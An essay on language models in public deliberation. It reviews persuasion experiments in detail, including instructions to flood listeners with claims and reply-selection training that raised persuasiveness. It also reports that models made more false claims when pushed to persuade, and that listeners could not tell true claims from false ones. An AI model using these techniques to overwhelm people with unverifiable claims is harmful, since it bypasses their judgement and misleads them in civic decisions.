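# Persuasive AI in public deliberation: sincerity, manipulation and the advantage of skilled speakers

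## Public deliberation and the three jobs language models do in it

Public deliberation is discussion in which people give one another reasons about a shared decision before it is made. It happens in council consultations, public hearings, citizens' assemblies and online forums, and theories of deliberative democracy treat it as a main source of a decision's authority. *The Oxford Handbook of Deliberative Democracy* (Bächtiger, Dryzek and colleagues, 2018) defines it minimally as communication in which people weigh and reflect on preferences, values and interests in matters of common concern. The definition is minimal because the handbook's contributors disagree about what belongs in deliberation. Some want well-justified argument and little else, while others also accept stories, personal experience and emotion.

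Large language models (models, for short) are AI systems that produce text in reply to text. They now do three jobs in public deliberation: drafting comments for citizens, summarising what citizens have written, and arguing with citizens directly. Whether this is welcome depends on both the models and the purpose of deliberation.

### What each forum gives up

A consultation is the easiest format to join, because a public body publishes a proposal, opens a comment period and lets anyone write in. Participation can be enormous, but Enríquez, Pei and Pentland (2026), in *Position: AI Should Facilitate Democratic Deliberation at Scale*, point out that commenters mostly broadcast their views without engaging with anybody else's, and that agencies struggle to extract much from the many near-duplicate comments. People meet face to face at hearings and town halls, but those events reward free time,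 confidence and rhetorical skill, and tend to lose shift workers, working parents and people who speak the language badly. A citizens' assembly gives a small group of residents, typically 50 to 200, the time and information to work through an issue. Online forums have room for everyone but often decay into echo chambers or hostility without careful moderation.

The political scientist James Fishkin argues that democracies face a trilemma. According to *Can AI Mediation Improve Democratic Deliberation?* (Tessler, Evans and colleagues, 2026), a democracy wants political equality (each voice counts the same), inclusion (as many people as possible take part) and deliberation (people think the issue through), but existing arrangements tend to secure two of these at the expense of the third. Mass voting is equal and inclusive but involves little thought. Online discussion can be inclusive and thoughtful,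 but organised interests and unequal access make it unequal. Fishkin's own deliberative polls, in which a sample of citizens discusses an issue in a structured way, are equal and thoughtful but hard to extend beyond a few hundred people.

Much of the interest in models comes from the hope that they can ease this trilemma. A model can read each additional comment in almost none of the time a team of officials would need. Some researchers have gone further and used models to mediate between people who disagree.

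### Why an exchange of reasons might give a decision authority

Gutmann and Thompson (2004), in *What Deliberative Democracy Means*, start from the requirement that people justify to one another the laws they impose on one another. They add that the reasons must be public and that the people who receive them must be able to understand them. The discussion must also end in a decision that binds everyone for a time but stays open to later challenge.

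The argument that deliberation makes decisions legitimate depends on what it offers the people who lose. Resources are scarce and values conflict, so nearly every decision leaves somebody with less than they wanted. If the outcome reflects only bargaining power, the loser learns only that the other side was stronger. But if officials considered her claim on its merits and explained why other claims outweighed it, she has some reason to accept the result even if she still thinks it mistaken, and she can use their explanation to reopen the matter later. Peter's *Deliberative democracy* quotes Joshua Cohen's influential version of the ideal, in which justification "proceeds through public argument and reasoning among equal citizens".

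This has some empirical support. Enríquez and colleagues cite research in which people accepted even unfavourable outcomes more readily when they believed the process was fair and inclusive. But people may also accept a rigged process that looks fair, so their acceptance doesn't establish legitimacy.

Another argument for deliberation is that it finds better answers. Estlund (2006), in *Democracy and the Real Speech Situation*, describes an ideal deliberative situation in which everyone with a stake has an equal say, without prejudice or differences in wealth, power or honesty. Because many perspectives are heard and nobody's status affects the result, it tends to follow the weight of the reasons. Critics reply that actual deliberation favours the articulate. Estlund doubts that real politics should copy the ideal as closely as it can. When one side has already used its power, restraint by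 the other leaves the imbalance in place, and disruptive tactics may serve the purposes of the ideal better than calm reason-giving. He reserves the strict norms for formal settings such as legislatures and town meetings, and allows looser ones in the ordinary politics of speeches, advertising and letters to the editor. A council's consultation is plausibly close to the formal settings and a campaign group's website is not, so a single standard may not fit both.

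### The street, the shopkeeper and the 4,000 comments

Suppose a city wants to close a shopping street to cars and asks the public to comment on the plan. A shopkeeper there, who speaks little English, fears that her older customers will stop coming and that delivery vans will no longer reach her door. She explains this to a model in her own language, the model drafts a comment in fluent English, and she sends it in. The council receives 4,000 comments and uses a model to summarise them in a few pages for the councillors who will vote. Meanwhile, a campaign group in favour of the closure runs a chatbot that argues with residents online.

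The case is invented, but its parts have real counterparts. Thomas's *AI-assisted emails to council adding to 'volume and complexity' of staff workload* (November 2026) reports a growing "wave" of AI-assisted comments and complaints to Newport City Council in Wales. Zaghouani's *Cultural Adaptation in Large Language Models for Political Discourse* (2026) lists translating and summarising public input among the current uses of models. Commercial tools for analysing consultations have also multiplied. Consultation Guru's *AI can hear what is said. But who is it listening to …?* (2026), a practitioner's blog post, describes a product that transcribes small-group conversations and analyses them while the participants are still in the room and can dispute the analysis. The 4,000 commenters have no such chance unless the council arranges one. Reboot Democracy's *Democracy's Compression Problem*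 points out that condensing is never neutral, because whoever condenses decides what the institution will see.

Summerfield, Argyle and colleagues expected in *How will advanced AI systems impact democracy?* (2024) that campaigners could soon use chatbots for canvassing on an unprecedented scale, because it is easy to instruct a model to hold a persuasive conversation over several turns.

### Seeking understanding and seeking an effect

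The best-known vocabulary for judging such contributions comes from the German philosopher Jürgen Habermas (1929–2026), who did much to revive the idea of deliberation in modern democratic theory. He distinguishes two ways of using speech to get people to act together. According to an earlier version of the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Jürgen Habermas*, a person who acts strategically works on other people's desires and fears to get them to do what a goal requires, while a person who acts communicatively tries to reach a shared understanding that the goal is reasonable. If the campaign group threatened the shopkeeper with a boycott unless she withdrew her comment, she might withdraw it without changing her view of the plan. If the group convinced her that vans could use the back lane, she would withdraw the objection because she no longer held it.

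On Habermas's more careful definition, a speaker can pursue further effects, such as winning, without speaking strategically, so long as she pursues them through an understanding that she seeks without reservation. The shopkeeper can therefore act communicatively while plainly wanting the plan to fail. The more troubling case, which Habermas calls latently strategic, is the speaker who uses language in the ordinary way but lets listeners wrongly believe that her aim is understanding.

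What makes rational agreement possible, in his view, is that every serious utterance raises three claims at once. The shopkeeper writes that the closure will cut off her deliveries:

- **Truth:** the closure will in fact have this effect. An engineer could challenge this by pointing to the back lane.
- **Rightness:** her statement is appropriate here, given the norms the participants share. A resident could object that one trader's convenience has no place in a decision about public space.
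- **Sincerity:** she means what she writes. A sceptic could suspect that a motoring lobby put her up to it.

By speaking, a person implicitly guarantees that she could give good reasons for her claims if asked, and her listeners remain free to accept or reject those claims. Habermas calls these "validity claims", and the guarantee behind them connects ordinary talk to giving reasons.

Critics have weakened the theory considerably. The current Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry *Jürgen Habermas* judges the case for exactly three claims to be question-begging, and the critic Dorschel notes that people also reject utterances for their volume or style. Joseph Heath argues that only the claim to truth helps determine what an utterance means. Several critics add that Habermas wrongly pictures strategic actors as selfish and solitary. This objection matters for the campaign group, whose members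 may want cleaner air for everybody and may cooperate loyally while choosing every word for its effect. Most commentators also think he never proved his boldest thesis, that strategic speech is parasitic on communicative speech.

Judging a consultation requires much less than that thesis. It is enough that the two aims differ and that a listener can challenge a contribution as false, out of place or insincere. But both the distinction between aims and these challenges assume a speaker who has aims.

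### Who intends what a model writes?

Developers build a model in two stages. In pre-training, the model predicts each next word in vast quantities of text, and the training procedure adjusts the model's internal numbers to make the actual next word more probable. In post-training, developers adjust the model towards answers that people or other models rate highly. Tessler and colleagues describe a mediation system that began as a next-word predictor. Its developers then trained one copy to write statements for a group, using statements that participants had rated well, and another to predict how each participant would rank the candidate statements. Once a model is in use, instructions shape its text further without changing the model itself. Some come from the operator, the person or body that deploys it in a forum, and some from the user who types to it. The shopkeeper is both operator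 and user, whereas the chatbot's operator and user are different people who may want opposite things.

Each layer can shift political content. Summerfield and colleagues report that models reflect a wide spectrum of opinion after pre-training, and that some kinds of post-training tilted their answers to multiple-choice questions in a libertarian and progressive direction. The same models readily adopted Republican or Democratic views when told to play such a character. Summerfield and colleagues caution that forced-choice questions differ from everyday use, where models can answer freely and mostly give balanced replies. These findings concern models from 2024 and earlier, so they provide little evidence about the leanings of current models, but each layer still acts in the same way.

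*I understand your perspective* (Dönmez and Falenska, 2026) shows how hard it can be to trace a phrase to anyone's purpose. The researchers took posts from ChangeMyView, a Reddit forum where people state an opinion and invite others to change their mind, and gave them to three older models with an added line offering one chance to change the writer's view. Nearly every reply expressed trust in the other person, often by opening with the phrase in the paper's title, although the instruction hadn't asked for this. Among human comments that had changed somebody's mind, trust was the second rarest of the nine kinds of social signal the researchers counted. They attribute the pattern to training on human preferences, which is plausible but remains an inference, because they compared finished models with human writers and not the same models before and after post-training.

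The campaign group's chatbot might write to the shopkeeper, "I understand how worried you must be about your shop." The developer had never heard of the street and wanted replies that raters would like. The campaign group instructed the chatbot to win support for the closure, but nobody there wrote or saw this sentence. The shopkeeper had mentioned the worry herself. None of them intended to say this to her, and whether the model did is disputed.

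*AI Knows When It's Being Watched* (2026) proposes a way of describing such cases without settling that dispute. It introduces the term "functional strategic action" for behaviour that has the structure of strategic action, because the form of a message adapts to its likely reception, but lacks the conscious aims that Habermas presupposed in human speakers. The term is useful for describing the behaviour, but the shopkeeper cannot learn from it whom to hold to the guarantee that ordinarily comes with speech.

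### Three questions, three jobs

One question is whether a model's persuasion can be sincere, meaning that what a speaker expresses matches what the speaker believes, feels or intends. The shopkeeper has beliefs and fears to compare her draft with, although with little English she may be badly placed to make the comparison herself. The chatbot writes for a campaign group whose members may believe wholeheartedly in the closure and have never read what it writes in their name. The question fits the summary less well, because the summary is supposed to report other people's views and express none. A councillor would naturally worry about whether it is true, that is, whether the residents wrote this and in these proportions.

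Manipulation is, roughly, influence that bypasses or misuses a person's judgement, though philosophers disagree about what exactly makes influence manipulative. The chatbot is the most obvious concern because its operator wants to change minds, but it could manipulate people without anyone in the campaign group having chosen a manipulative tactic. The summary has few readers, but those readers vote, and because they take it for information, they are less on guard than they would be with a campaigner. The draft may sway councillors with phrases the shopkeeper would not have chosen, and it may also persuade the shopkeeper herself of the case the model made for her.

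The three jobs also affect the advantage of fluent speakers differently. Drafting help seems to remove a barrier for the shopkeeper, but residents who already wrote well can use the same tool, and officials who have read several hundred polished comments may stop giving credit for polish. Her English hardly matters in the summary, but a few pages drawn from 4,000 comments may leave out one trader's point about delivery vans. The chatbot argues against her in far better English than hers and can keep arguing indefinitely, but it can also answer her in her own language, which the campaign's human volunteers probably cannot do.

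## How strongly models persuade, and by what means

The campaign group set up its chatbot to change residents' minds about the street. Persuasion here means influence through communication that aims at, or works towards, changing what someone believes or does. *Lies, Damned Lies, and Distributional Language Statistics* (Jones and Bergen, 2024) adds that persuasion appeals to a person's own thinking and that the person can in principle resist it.

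Persuasion differs from coercion in that people can resist it. A council that fines drivers for entering the street changes what they do, whatever they think of the closure. A nudge changes how a choice is presented. If the consultation form arrived with "I support the closure" already ticked, more people would probably leave it ticked, without having been given a reason to. Informing is harder to separate from persuading, because the same sentence can do both. "Vans may use the back lane until eleven" is information on a council notice that also lists the drawbacks. If the campaign's chatbot picks out that one fact because the shopkeeper has mentioned her deliveries, the sentence is still true, but it is now being used to persuade her.

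Rational persuasion gives reasons and evidence that listeners can examine and reject, while manipulation bypasses their judgement. Jones and Bergen doubt that the line between the two is always clear, and give the selective use of facts as an example. Most persuasion experiments measure how far opinions move without trying to distinguish the two, so a shift produced by a misleading statistic counts the same as one produced by a sound argument.

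### Measuring a change of mind

Most recent experiments use the same basic design. Participants read a few statements of a political position and rate their agreement with each from 0 to 100. Researchers then randomly assign them either to a conversation with a model that argues for the position or to a control group, whose members typically chat about something unrelated. Afterwards, everyone rates the same statements again. The persuasive effect is the average final rating among people who had the persuasive conversation minus the average in the control group. Researchers usually adjust for each person's initial ratings, which makes the estimate more precise.

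Suppose residents in such a study start with an average rating of 40 for the closure. Those who talk to the chatbot end at 52, and the control group ends at 42. The effect is 10 points rather than 12, because ratings rose by 2 points without any persuasion. Everybody may have moved a little, so a 10-point effect does not mean that ten people in every hundred changed sides. Some studies report the share of participants who support a policy afterwards, and those percentages are not comparable with points on the scale.

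How persuasive people find a message rarely matches how much it changes their attitudes, so asking them is a poor way to measure persuasion. Chen, Kalla and colleagues (2025), in *A Framework to Assess the Persuasion Risks Large Language Model Chatbots Pose*, criticise OpenAI on these grounds for relying mainly on such impressions when it assessed its o1 model.

### What makes one model more persuasive than another

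In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025) applied the same method to 76,977 British adults, recruited through Prolific, which pays people to take part in online studies. Each participant discussed one of 707 political issues with one of 19 models. Participants had to stay for two turns and could continue for up to ten. On average they stayed for seven turns, or nine minutes. The researchers randomly assigned each conversation one of eight instructions on how to argue, so they could separate the effect of the strategy from that of the model.

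OpenAI's GPT-4o was 41% more persuasive in conversation than through a 200-word message it had written on the same issue, and the larger GPT-4.5 was 52% more persuasive. Between 36% and 42% of GPT-4o's effect remained a month later.

Size helped less than many people had feared. A tenfold increase in the computing power used to train a model was associated with a gain of about 1.6 points. Post-training could make a bigger difference. Two versions of GPT-4o that the researchers believed to be the same size differed by 3.5 points in a direct comparison. The researchers also post-trained models specifically to persuade. They trained a second model on 56,283 earlier conversations to predict which reply would shift a listener most. At each turn, the chatbot drafted at least a dozen replies and sent the one with the highest prediction. This added 2.3 points to openly available models. It raised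 a small one, Llama-3.1-8B, from about 6 points to about 9, level with the much larger August 2024 version of GPT-4o. Commercial models that had already gone through their developers' own post-training gained only about 0.6 points. A campaign group with little money could therefore get close to the persuasiveness of a leading model of the time, provided it had the conversations to train on.

Personalisation, the method that has worried commentators most, added 0.4 points on average and never more than one. To personalise the messages, the researchers gave models a participant's initial opinion and her reasons for it, and in some versions also her age, party and other details.

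The choice of instruction made a larger difference. Models told to present plenty of facts and evidence moved people by 10.6 points, against 8.3 for models told only to be as persuasive as possible. Moral reframing, which fits the case to the listener's values, and deep canvassing, which first draws out the listener's own views, have a good reputation among campaigners, but both did worse than the plain instruction to persuade. The newer GPT-4o made more than 25 checkable claims per conversation under the information instruction and fewer than 10 under the others. Across instructions, each additional claim was associated with a gain of about 0.3 points.

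The models' claims were mostly accurate, but less so when the models were most persuasive. A model with web search checked 466,769 claims and rated 81% of them accurate. Its ratings agreed closely with those of professional fact-checkers on a sample. The newer GPT-4o was about 13 percentage points less accurate than its predecessor, and its share of accurate claims fell from 78% to 62% when it was instructed to provide information. Training openly available models for persuasion lowered their accuracy by about 2 percentage points. In the most persuasive combinations of model, training and instruction, conversations shifted people's views by 15.9 points on average, and by 26.5 points among those who had disagreed at the start. Nearly 30% of the claims in those conversations were inaccurate, compared with 16% in an average conversation.

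The falsehoods probably did little of the persuading. When the researchers told one model to make information up, it became no more persuasive, though the test was rather weak because the instruction raised the share of inaccurate claims by only 2.5 percentage points. The result fits an explanation from David Rand, a senior researcher on the project, who says in *AI chatbots can effectively sway voters* (Waldron, 2026) that a model under pressure to keep producing claims eventually runs out of true ones. If so, the trade-off between persuasion and accuracy isn't fixed. Training models to imitate successful conversations made them nearly 5 percentage points more accurate without making them measurably less persuasive, so an operator could probably improve accuracy with little loss of persuasiveness.

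### Candidates, and questions people know less about

Lin and colleagues tested whether AI models could shift opinions about presidential candidates, which should be harder to change than opinions about a policy. They ran their experiments around three national elections, and *AI chatbots can persuade voters* (Vargiu and Nai, 2025) reviews the results. Two months before the 2024 American election, more than 2,300 people exchanged three rounds of messages with a model that argued for Kamala Harris or for Donald Trump. Waldron reports that the pro-Harris model moved likely Trump voters 3.9 points towards Harris on a 100-point scale, and the pro-Trump model moved likely Harris voters 1.5 points towards Trump. The first shift is roughly four times the effect of the campaign advertisements that researchers tested in 2016 and 2020. About a third of the effect remained a month later.

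The models moved voters on the opposing side by about 10 points in both Canada (1,530 participants) and Poland (2,118). The largest shift came in a smaller experiment on a Massachusetts ballot measure to legalise psychedelic drugs, according to Scientific American's *AI Chatbots Are Shockingly Good at Political Persuasion*. This is probably because Americans had mostly made up their minds about Trump and Harris but had thought much less about psychedelics. A plan to close one shopping street is more like the ballot measure, so the presidential result, the smallest of these shifts, may be a poor guide to what the campaign group's chatbot could do.

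Here too, the models became far less persuasive when the researchers stopped them from using facts. In all three countries, models arguing for right-leaning candidates made more inaccurate claims than models arguing for left-leaning ones, even when instructed to stay truthful. Politically balanced groups of laypeople confirmed the difference. Vargiu and Nai suspect that an imbalance in what the models had learned caused it. Two campaigns using the same model might therefore mislead their audiences to different degrees without either intending to.

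### Against people who are good at it

None of this showed that a model could beat a skilled human. Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026), in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, tested this in four experiments between October 2025 and May 2026, with 18,978 conversations and 6,923 listeners. A web application randomly matched each listener on arrival with a model or a human persuader, and listeners weren't told which. Three of the experiments used ten British policy questions, and the median conversation lasted 14 minutes. The models, among them Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 and OpenAI's GPT-5.4, used the information instruction that had performed best in 2025.

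The researchers gave the human side considerable advantages. They ran a four-round tournament among 1,154 ordinary people and invited roughly the best tenth. They recruited debaters who had all reached at least the semi-finals of a major international competition, including four world champions, and let them vote on which positions to argue. They also hired professional canvassers with a median of about 10,000 career conversations. The best performers in every group except the random laypeople could win up to £1,000.

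| Human persuaders | Preparation | Effect on listeners (points) | AI's lead (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 132 random laypeople | None | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| 87 laypeople selected by tournament | 4 days' notice, 3 hours of practice | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| 19 professional canvassers | 7 days' notice | 6.9 | 5.9 |
| 56 elite debaters | 21 days' notice, 8 hours of paid research | 8.3 | 4.6 |
| 43 of these debaters after coaching | About 8 further hours with a coaching tool | 9.7 | 4.1 |

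No individual human was estimated to be as persuasive as the AI. The researchers estimated each person's persuasiveness separately, counting the coached debaters twice, and the highest of the 318 estimates was 9.9 points, compared with 13.9 for the AI. Among listeners who initially opposed the position, 48% of those who talked to an AI ended up supporting it, compared with between 24% and 34% for the different groups of human persuaders. Persuaders who said they had relied on stories, shared values or careful listening did no better than those who led with information.

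Coaching increased debaters' effect on listeners by only about one point, too little to distinguish from chance. Debaters could talk to the AI that had beaten them, read its instructions, see how far each of their own conversations had moved the listener, and look up what the AI would have written at any point. Afterwards they wrote 19% more words per message and made 54% more checkable claims. The gap between the AI and the debaters narrowed more than the table suggests, because the table's 4.6 comes from an average over three experiments. Within each experiment, the AI's lead fell from 6.0 points before coaching to 4.1 after it.

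### The same model at human speed

In the first experiment, a debater took about 95 seconds to write a 54-word reply, while the AI's replies averaged 294 words and began to arrive in under a second. The researchers therefore made some of the models wait about 92 seconds and write about 55 words at a time. Under those conditions, the AI's lead over the coached debaters fell to an estimated 0.0 points (95% confidence interval −1.7 to +1.6).

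They attribute this to throughput, the rate at which a persuader can give a listener information. The unconstrained AI made about 37 checkable claims per conversation and the slowed version about 12. Listeners rated the slowed version about 12 points lower for the strength of its arguments and for how much they had learned, but the drop was only about half as large for how understood they felt. Across 13 groups of human and AI persuaders, the average number of claims accounted for 89% of the variation in persuasive effect. Whether the persuader was human or AI made no detectable difference once the analysis controlled for the number of claims.

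This is good evidence that speed and length together produce the AI's lead. It's weaker evidence about the claims in particular, because slowing the models changed the waiting time, the length and the number of claims all at once, and the number of claims wasn't randomly assigned. The set-up also held the humans back somewhat, because they couldn't paste in prepared text or start typing while they waited for an answer. A campaign volunteer with a file of stock replies could do both.

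In *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models*, Chen, Kalla and Le (2026) tested seven models on 19,145 people in the United States, with arguments about immigration and the minimum wage. They borrowed the information instruction word for word. Overall, the instruction made no difference to persuasion. It seemed to help Anthropic's Claude and xAI's Grok a little, but it cut the increase in the share of participants on GPT-5's side from 20 percentage points to 11. The team also had another model rate 4,790 conversations for ten strategies. Prominent sources and numbers had no association with persuasion, while calls to action, such as a suggestion to ring one's representative, had the strongest.

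The causation in that last result may be reversed, since a chatbot is more likely to suggest a phone call to someone it has already persuaded, and Chen, Kalla and Le warn against reading the result as cause and effect. Their ratings also measured how prominent the evidence was, not how many claims a model made. Even so, the throughput explanation doesn't provide a method of persuasion that works for every model. In their second experiment, the chatbots typically wrote 757 words to the participant's 68. Telling a model that already writes this much to add more facts may not make it much more persuasive.

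### Signatures and donations

A change in the opinion people report on a scale may not lead to action, but models can also persuade people to act. In *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions*, Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues (2026) asked 14,779 British adults to sign real petitions with their own names and email addresses. Conversations with a model raised the share who signed by 12.8 percentage points in one experiment and 19.7 in another.

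Across models and strategies, the researchers found no correlation between the effect on attitudes and the effect on signatures. Of the eight strategies in their second experiment, the information instruction was among the best at changing attitudes and the worst at producing signatures, though it still raised signing by 16.2 percentage points, against 23.7 for an instruction that let the model combine all the strategies. With only eight strategies and, in the first experiment, fifteen conditions to compare, the researchers could easily have missed a modest correlation. But attitudes shifted mainly among people who had not supported the cause, while the extra signatures came mainly from people who already did. The campaign group's chatbot might therefore do more by getting residents who like the closure to write to the council than by persuading those who don't.

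Donations showed a similar pattern in the last experiment of the human-expert study. The researchers hired 18 canvassers from a British firm that had raised £824,297 for Save the Children between 2016 and 2023, and compared them with Claude Opus 4.6, which they had instructed to explain concretely what a donation achieves. Each participant could donate any part of a £1 bonus. Compared with a conversation about something unrelated, the canvassers raised the average donation by about 7 pence and the AI raised it by about 21 pence. The AI's effect was about three times as large, but results with a £1 bonus are weak evidence about requests for larger sums, such as £50.

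Most of these effects faded. In September 2026 the team contacted its listeners again, and 2,782 of those who had discussed policy rated their views a second time, typically ten months after the conversation. The AI's effect on them had shrunk from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' from 7.3 to 0.4, which is indistinguishable from zero. Neither the AI nor the canvassers had a detectable effect on responses to a new donation request. Short-lived effects could still matter in a consultation, which may close a few weeks after it opens, because a councillor reading a comment cannot tell how long its writer will hold that view.

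### A better argument, or more than anyone can check

If models win by making more claims, the effect of those extra claims on listeners matters a great deal. Stafford, in *Language models are persuasive*, a newsletter essay on the two large studies of 2025, finds the result reassuring. He argues that no special wording is involved and that people are persuaded by evidence and arguments, as they should be. The results from the slowed-down models partly support him, because without its advantage in volume the AI had no other technique for beating a good debater. Participants in these studies also changed their minds on questions where political scientists had often thought people immovable.

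Thirty-seven claims in a 14-minute conversation is about one every 23 seconds, including the time the listener spends typing her replies. Suppose the chatbot tells the shopkeeper that shops in another city gained customers after a similar closure. She could ask which shops, and how the customers were counted, but the chatbot would answer almost at once with half a dozen more claims. Habermas's account of deliberation depends on the listener's freedom to accept or reject what a speaker puts to her. The shopkeeper has that freedom in principle, but she doesn't have enough time during the conversation to use it.

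Listeners in the human-expert study did not distinguish accurate claims from inaccurate ones. The share of a persuader's information that was false had almost no correlation (0.05) with whether listeners felt that their partner had lied or made things up. Inaccurate claims were about as strongly associated as accurate ones with persuasion and with listeners' feeling that they had learned a lot. These results support the philosopher Adina Roskies's statement to Scientific American that "people are swayed by apparent facts, regardless of their accuracy".

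Stafford could answer that the listeners did nothing irrational, because a person who hears a plausible claim and can't look it up has some reason to give it weight. On this view, the fault lies with whoever supplied the falsehood. He also expects people to stop trusting models that mislead them. They may eventually, but only if they discover that they were misled, which they seldom did within a single conversation.

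Hackenburg and colleagues leave open why making more claims is more persuasive. Each claim may strengthen the case a little, or a longer list may be more likely to include the one argument that a particular listener cares about. The shopkeeper might ignore everything about air quality but be persuaded on hearing that vans can use the back lane. Both would be reasonable ways to change one's mind. But listeners may also take the number of arguments as a sign that the case is strong. If so, an operator could persuade them with many poor arguments.

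Opinions that people form without much scrutiny tend to fade sooner, so if the AI had merely overwhelmed its listeners, its effect should have faded faster than the humans' did. Instead, the AI kept 14% of its effect and the humans kept 5%, though so little of the human effect was left to measure that the comparison is weak evidence. A better test would hold the number of claims fixed and vary their quality, or give listeners time and a search engine. So far, the experiments show that people respond to reasons, but provide little evidence that they respond more to good ones. Whether overwhelming people with true claims could be manipulation depends on what counts as manipulation.

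What the chatbot replaces also matters. Campaign leaflets are selective too, and readers can't ask them questions. In the human-expert study, some models were more accurate than the human persuaders and others were far less accurate. A resident who would otherwise have read only slogans might be better informed after talking to an accurate model, even though its operator only wanted her support.

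### What is left of the sceptics' case

Several older reasons to doubt AI's persuasive power no longer hold. Huang and Wang's meta-analysis of 121 experiments, summarised in *Can AI Generate Useful Messages for Smoking Cessation Campaigns?*, found AI and human communicators about equally able to change attitudes, but this is no longer true of current models in written conversation. *Testing theories of political persuasion using AI* (Argyle, Busby and colleagues, 2025) found that interactive and tailored messages were not clearly more persuasive than a generic one. Later work largely agrees about tailoring, but a far larger study from the same year found a clear advantage for conversation.

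In two experiments with 10,417 people, Chen, Kalla and colleagues found that chatbots running on Claude 3.5 and 3.7 persuaded people no better than videos made by human advocates and campaigns. Within a year, Chen, Kalla and Le repeated the comparison with newer models, which did better than campaign advertisements. On immigration, the models raised support by 20.3 percentage points on average, compared with 13.5 for an advertisement. The gap was wider on the minimum wage, at 13.6 points for the models and 5.9 for the advertisement, though a technical fault forced the researchers to estimate the advertisement's effect from their earlier data.

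Doubts about whether these results apply in real settings have held up better. The participants had volunteered, were paid to talk about politics, and had never met the persuader. Those in the election experiments knew that the AI would try to persuade them, and their views still shifted (Nature Asia, 2025). But they heard only one side, whereas in an actual dispute over a street, the traders' association could run its own chatbot. All the conversations with the AI took place in text, which suits a machine that answers at length and almost at once. Face to face, the shopkeeper could interrupt, and she might know the volunteer at her door.

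People might also discount what a partisan chatbot tells them. *Perceived political bias in large language models reduces persuasive abilities* found ChatGPT less persuasive on economic questions when people saw it as politically biased. The campaign group's chatbot could meet the same resistance if it openly carries the group's name. Labelling a chatbot as an AI doesn't seem to have this effect, since Chen, Kalla and colleagues found theirs equally persuasive whether it introduced itself as a human or as an AI.

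The strongest remaining doubt is about how many people a persuasive message would reach. Laboratory studies pay people to take part, so they don't test whether voters would otherwise receive the message. Tappin (2025), in *For Digital Mass Persuasion, Exposure Matters More Than Persuasiveness*, argues that a message's total effect depends on how many people see it as well as on how far it moves each of them. If a leaflet moves 20,000 residents by half a point each and a chatbot moves 300 by 13 points each, the leaflet produces more than twice as much total change.

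In 2025, Chen, Kalla and colleagues estimated that persuading one voter by chatbot would cost between $48 and $74, compared with $100 by conventional campaigning, but that conventional methods were much easier to expand. Chatbots were then only as persuasive as advertisements, so the cost per voter has probably fallen since. Finding willing listeners is still difficult, but it may be getting easier. Hackenburg and colleagues cite reports that political campaigns already use AI to hold two-way text conversations with voters, and hundreds of millions of people now talk to general-purpose chatbots every week.

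A campaign also needs to reach far fewer people to influence a local consultation than a national election. If the campaign group's chatbot talked to a thousand sympathetic residents and got 300 who would otherwise have stayed silent to write in, their comments would make up 7.5% of the council's 4,000.

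## Whether a language model can be sincere

Suppose the campaign group's chatbot tells the shopkeeper, "I honestly believe this will be good for the street, and I care what happens to your shop." If a volunteer said this on her doorstep, she could wonder whether he meant it. It's less clear that she can wonder this about the chatbot, because sincere words match the speaker's beliefs or feelings, and the chatbot may not have any.

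### Sincerity and its neighbours

Markovits (2008) points out in *The Politics of Sincerity* that theorists often use "sincerity", "truthfulness" and "authenticity" interchangeably. But a speaker can easily have one of these qualities without the others, and can also be sincere without being accurate, or vice versa.

A resident writes that 20,000 cars use the street every day. He believes it, but he has misread the council's table, and the figure is 2,000. He is sincere but inaccurate. According to Putriningrum's *The Importance of Sincerity*, the philosopher Bernard Williams treated sincerity and accuracy as separate virtues. Accuracy is the active work of weeding out one's false beliefs, while sincerity is a more basic disposition to say what one thinks one believes. Conversely, a trader who tells the council that the closure will ruin him, but privately expects it to help, is insincere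 even if he does go bankrupt.

Truthfulness, a commitment to leaving listeners with a true picture, requires more than sincerity. A volunteer might believe everything she tells the shopkeeper about vans using the back lane, but not mention that they must leave by eleven, even though she knows the shop's deliveries come at noon. Authenticity means presenting oneself as one is. A mayor who believes in the closure and puts on a local accent to announce it is sincere about the plan but inauthentic in presenting it.

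Philosophers also disagree about what sincerity is for. On the traditional view, a sincere statement shows the listener what the speaker believes. Richard Moran, whose account Putriningrum examines, objects that people often misjudge their own beliefs, so even a sincere statement is an unreliable guide to them. He connects sincerity with responsibility instead. Someone who tells you something gives you her assurance, much as she would in a promise, and commits to giving reasons if you ask. She must also not consciously hold back a contrary belief. Putriningrum replies that people who speak without much thought may not know what they have committed to, so their assurance alone is a weak reason to believe them.

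On the traditional view, a language model would need beliefs to be sincere, while on Moran's it would need to be able to answer for what it writes.

### The argument against machine sincerity

The case against sincere machines, and against counting models among the participants in a deliberation, has five steps:

1. To be sincere is to express a state that one has, such as a belief, a feeling or an intention.
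2. A model has no such states, or does not speak from them.
3. So a model is neither sincere nor insincere.
4. Deliberation needs speakers whose sincerity others can test.
5. So a model cannot be a participant in deliberation.

If models are neither sincere nor insincere because they have no beliefs, they can't be liars either, since a liar hides a belief. Some philosophers instead call the output of models "bullshit", in Harry Frankfurt's sense of speech that is indifferent to the truth. Almotahari (2025) suggests in *Cooperative Speech, Semantic Competence, and AI* that even this may be too generous, because a bullshitter at least knows how truth ought to govern what people say. Wyatt, in *Output first*, proposes defining bullshit by the quality of the output instead of the speaker's attitudes. A council could apply that definition without knowing anything about machine minds, but it would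 learn only whether the text was good, which doesn't settle whether it was sincere, since a sincere comment can be badly argued.

### Whether a model can assert anything

Much of the dispute about what lies behind a model's words concerns assertion, which means presenting a statement as true in a way that makes the speaker answerable for it. People often make insincere assertions, so asserting something doesn't require believing it. But it is hard to see how a speaker could assert anything if she could not believe, disbelieve or answer for anything.

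Butlin and Viebahn (2025), in *AI assertion*, set two requirements for assertion. First, a speaker's output must have the function of describing how things are. A model that has only been pre-trained doesn't meet this requirement, because its output functions only as probable text, but training it further to give correct or well-grounded answers may give its output a descriptive function. Second, the people a speaker deals with must be able to sanction it. According to Williams and Bayne (2024), in *Chatting with Bots*, this means that people keep track of the speaker's credibility, the speaker is sensitive to their doing so, and losing credibility is bad for the speaker. People can keep track of how reliable a chatbot is, and post-training arguably makes models sensitive to human judgements of their credibility. But Butlin and Viebahn doubt that losing credibility is bad for a model. They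 imagine a thermometer with a button for reporting wrong readings, which cleans and recalibrates itself after enough presses. This doesn't punish the thermometer, because it has nothing to lose.

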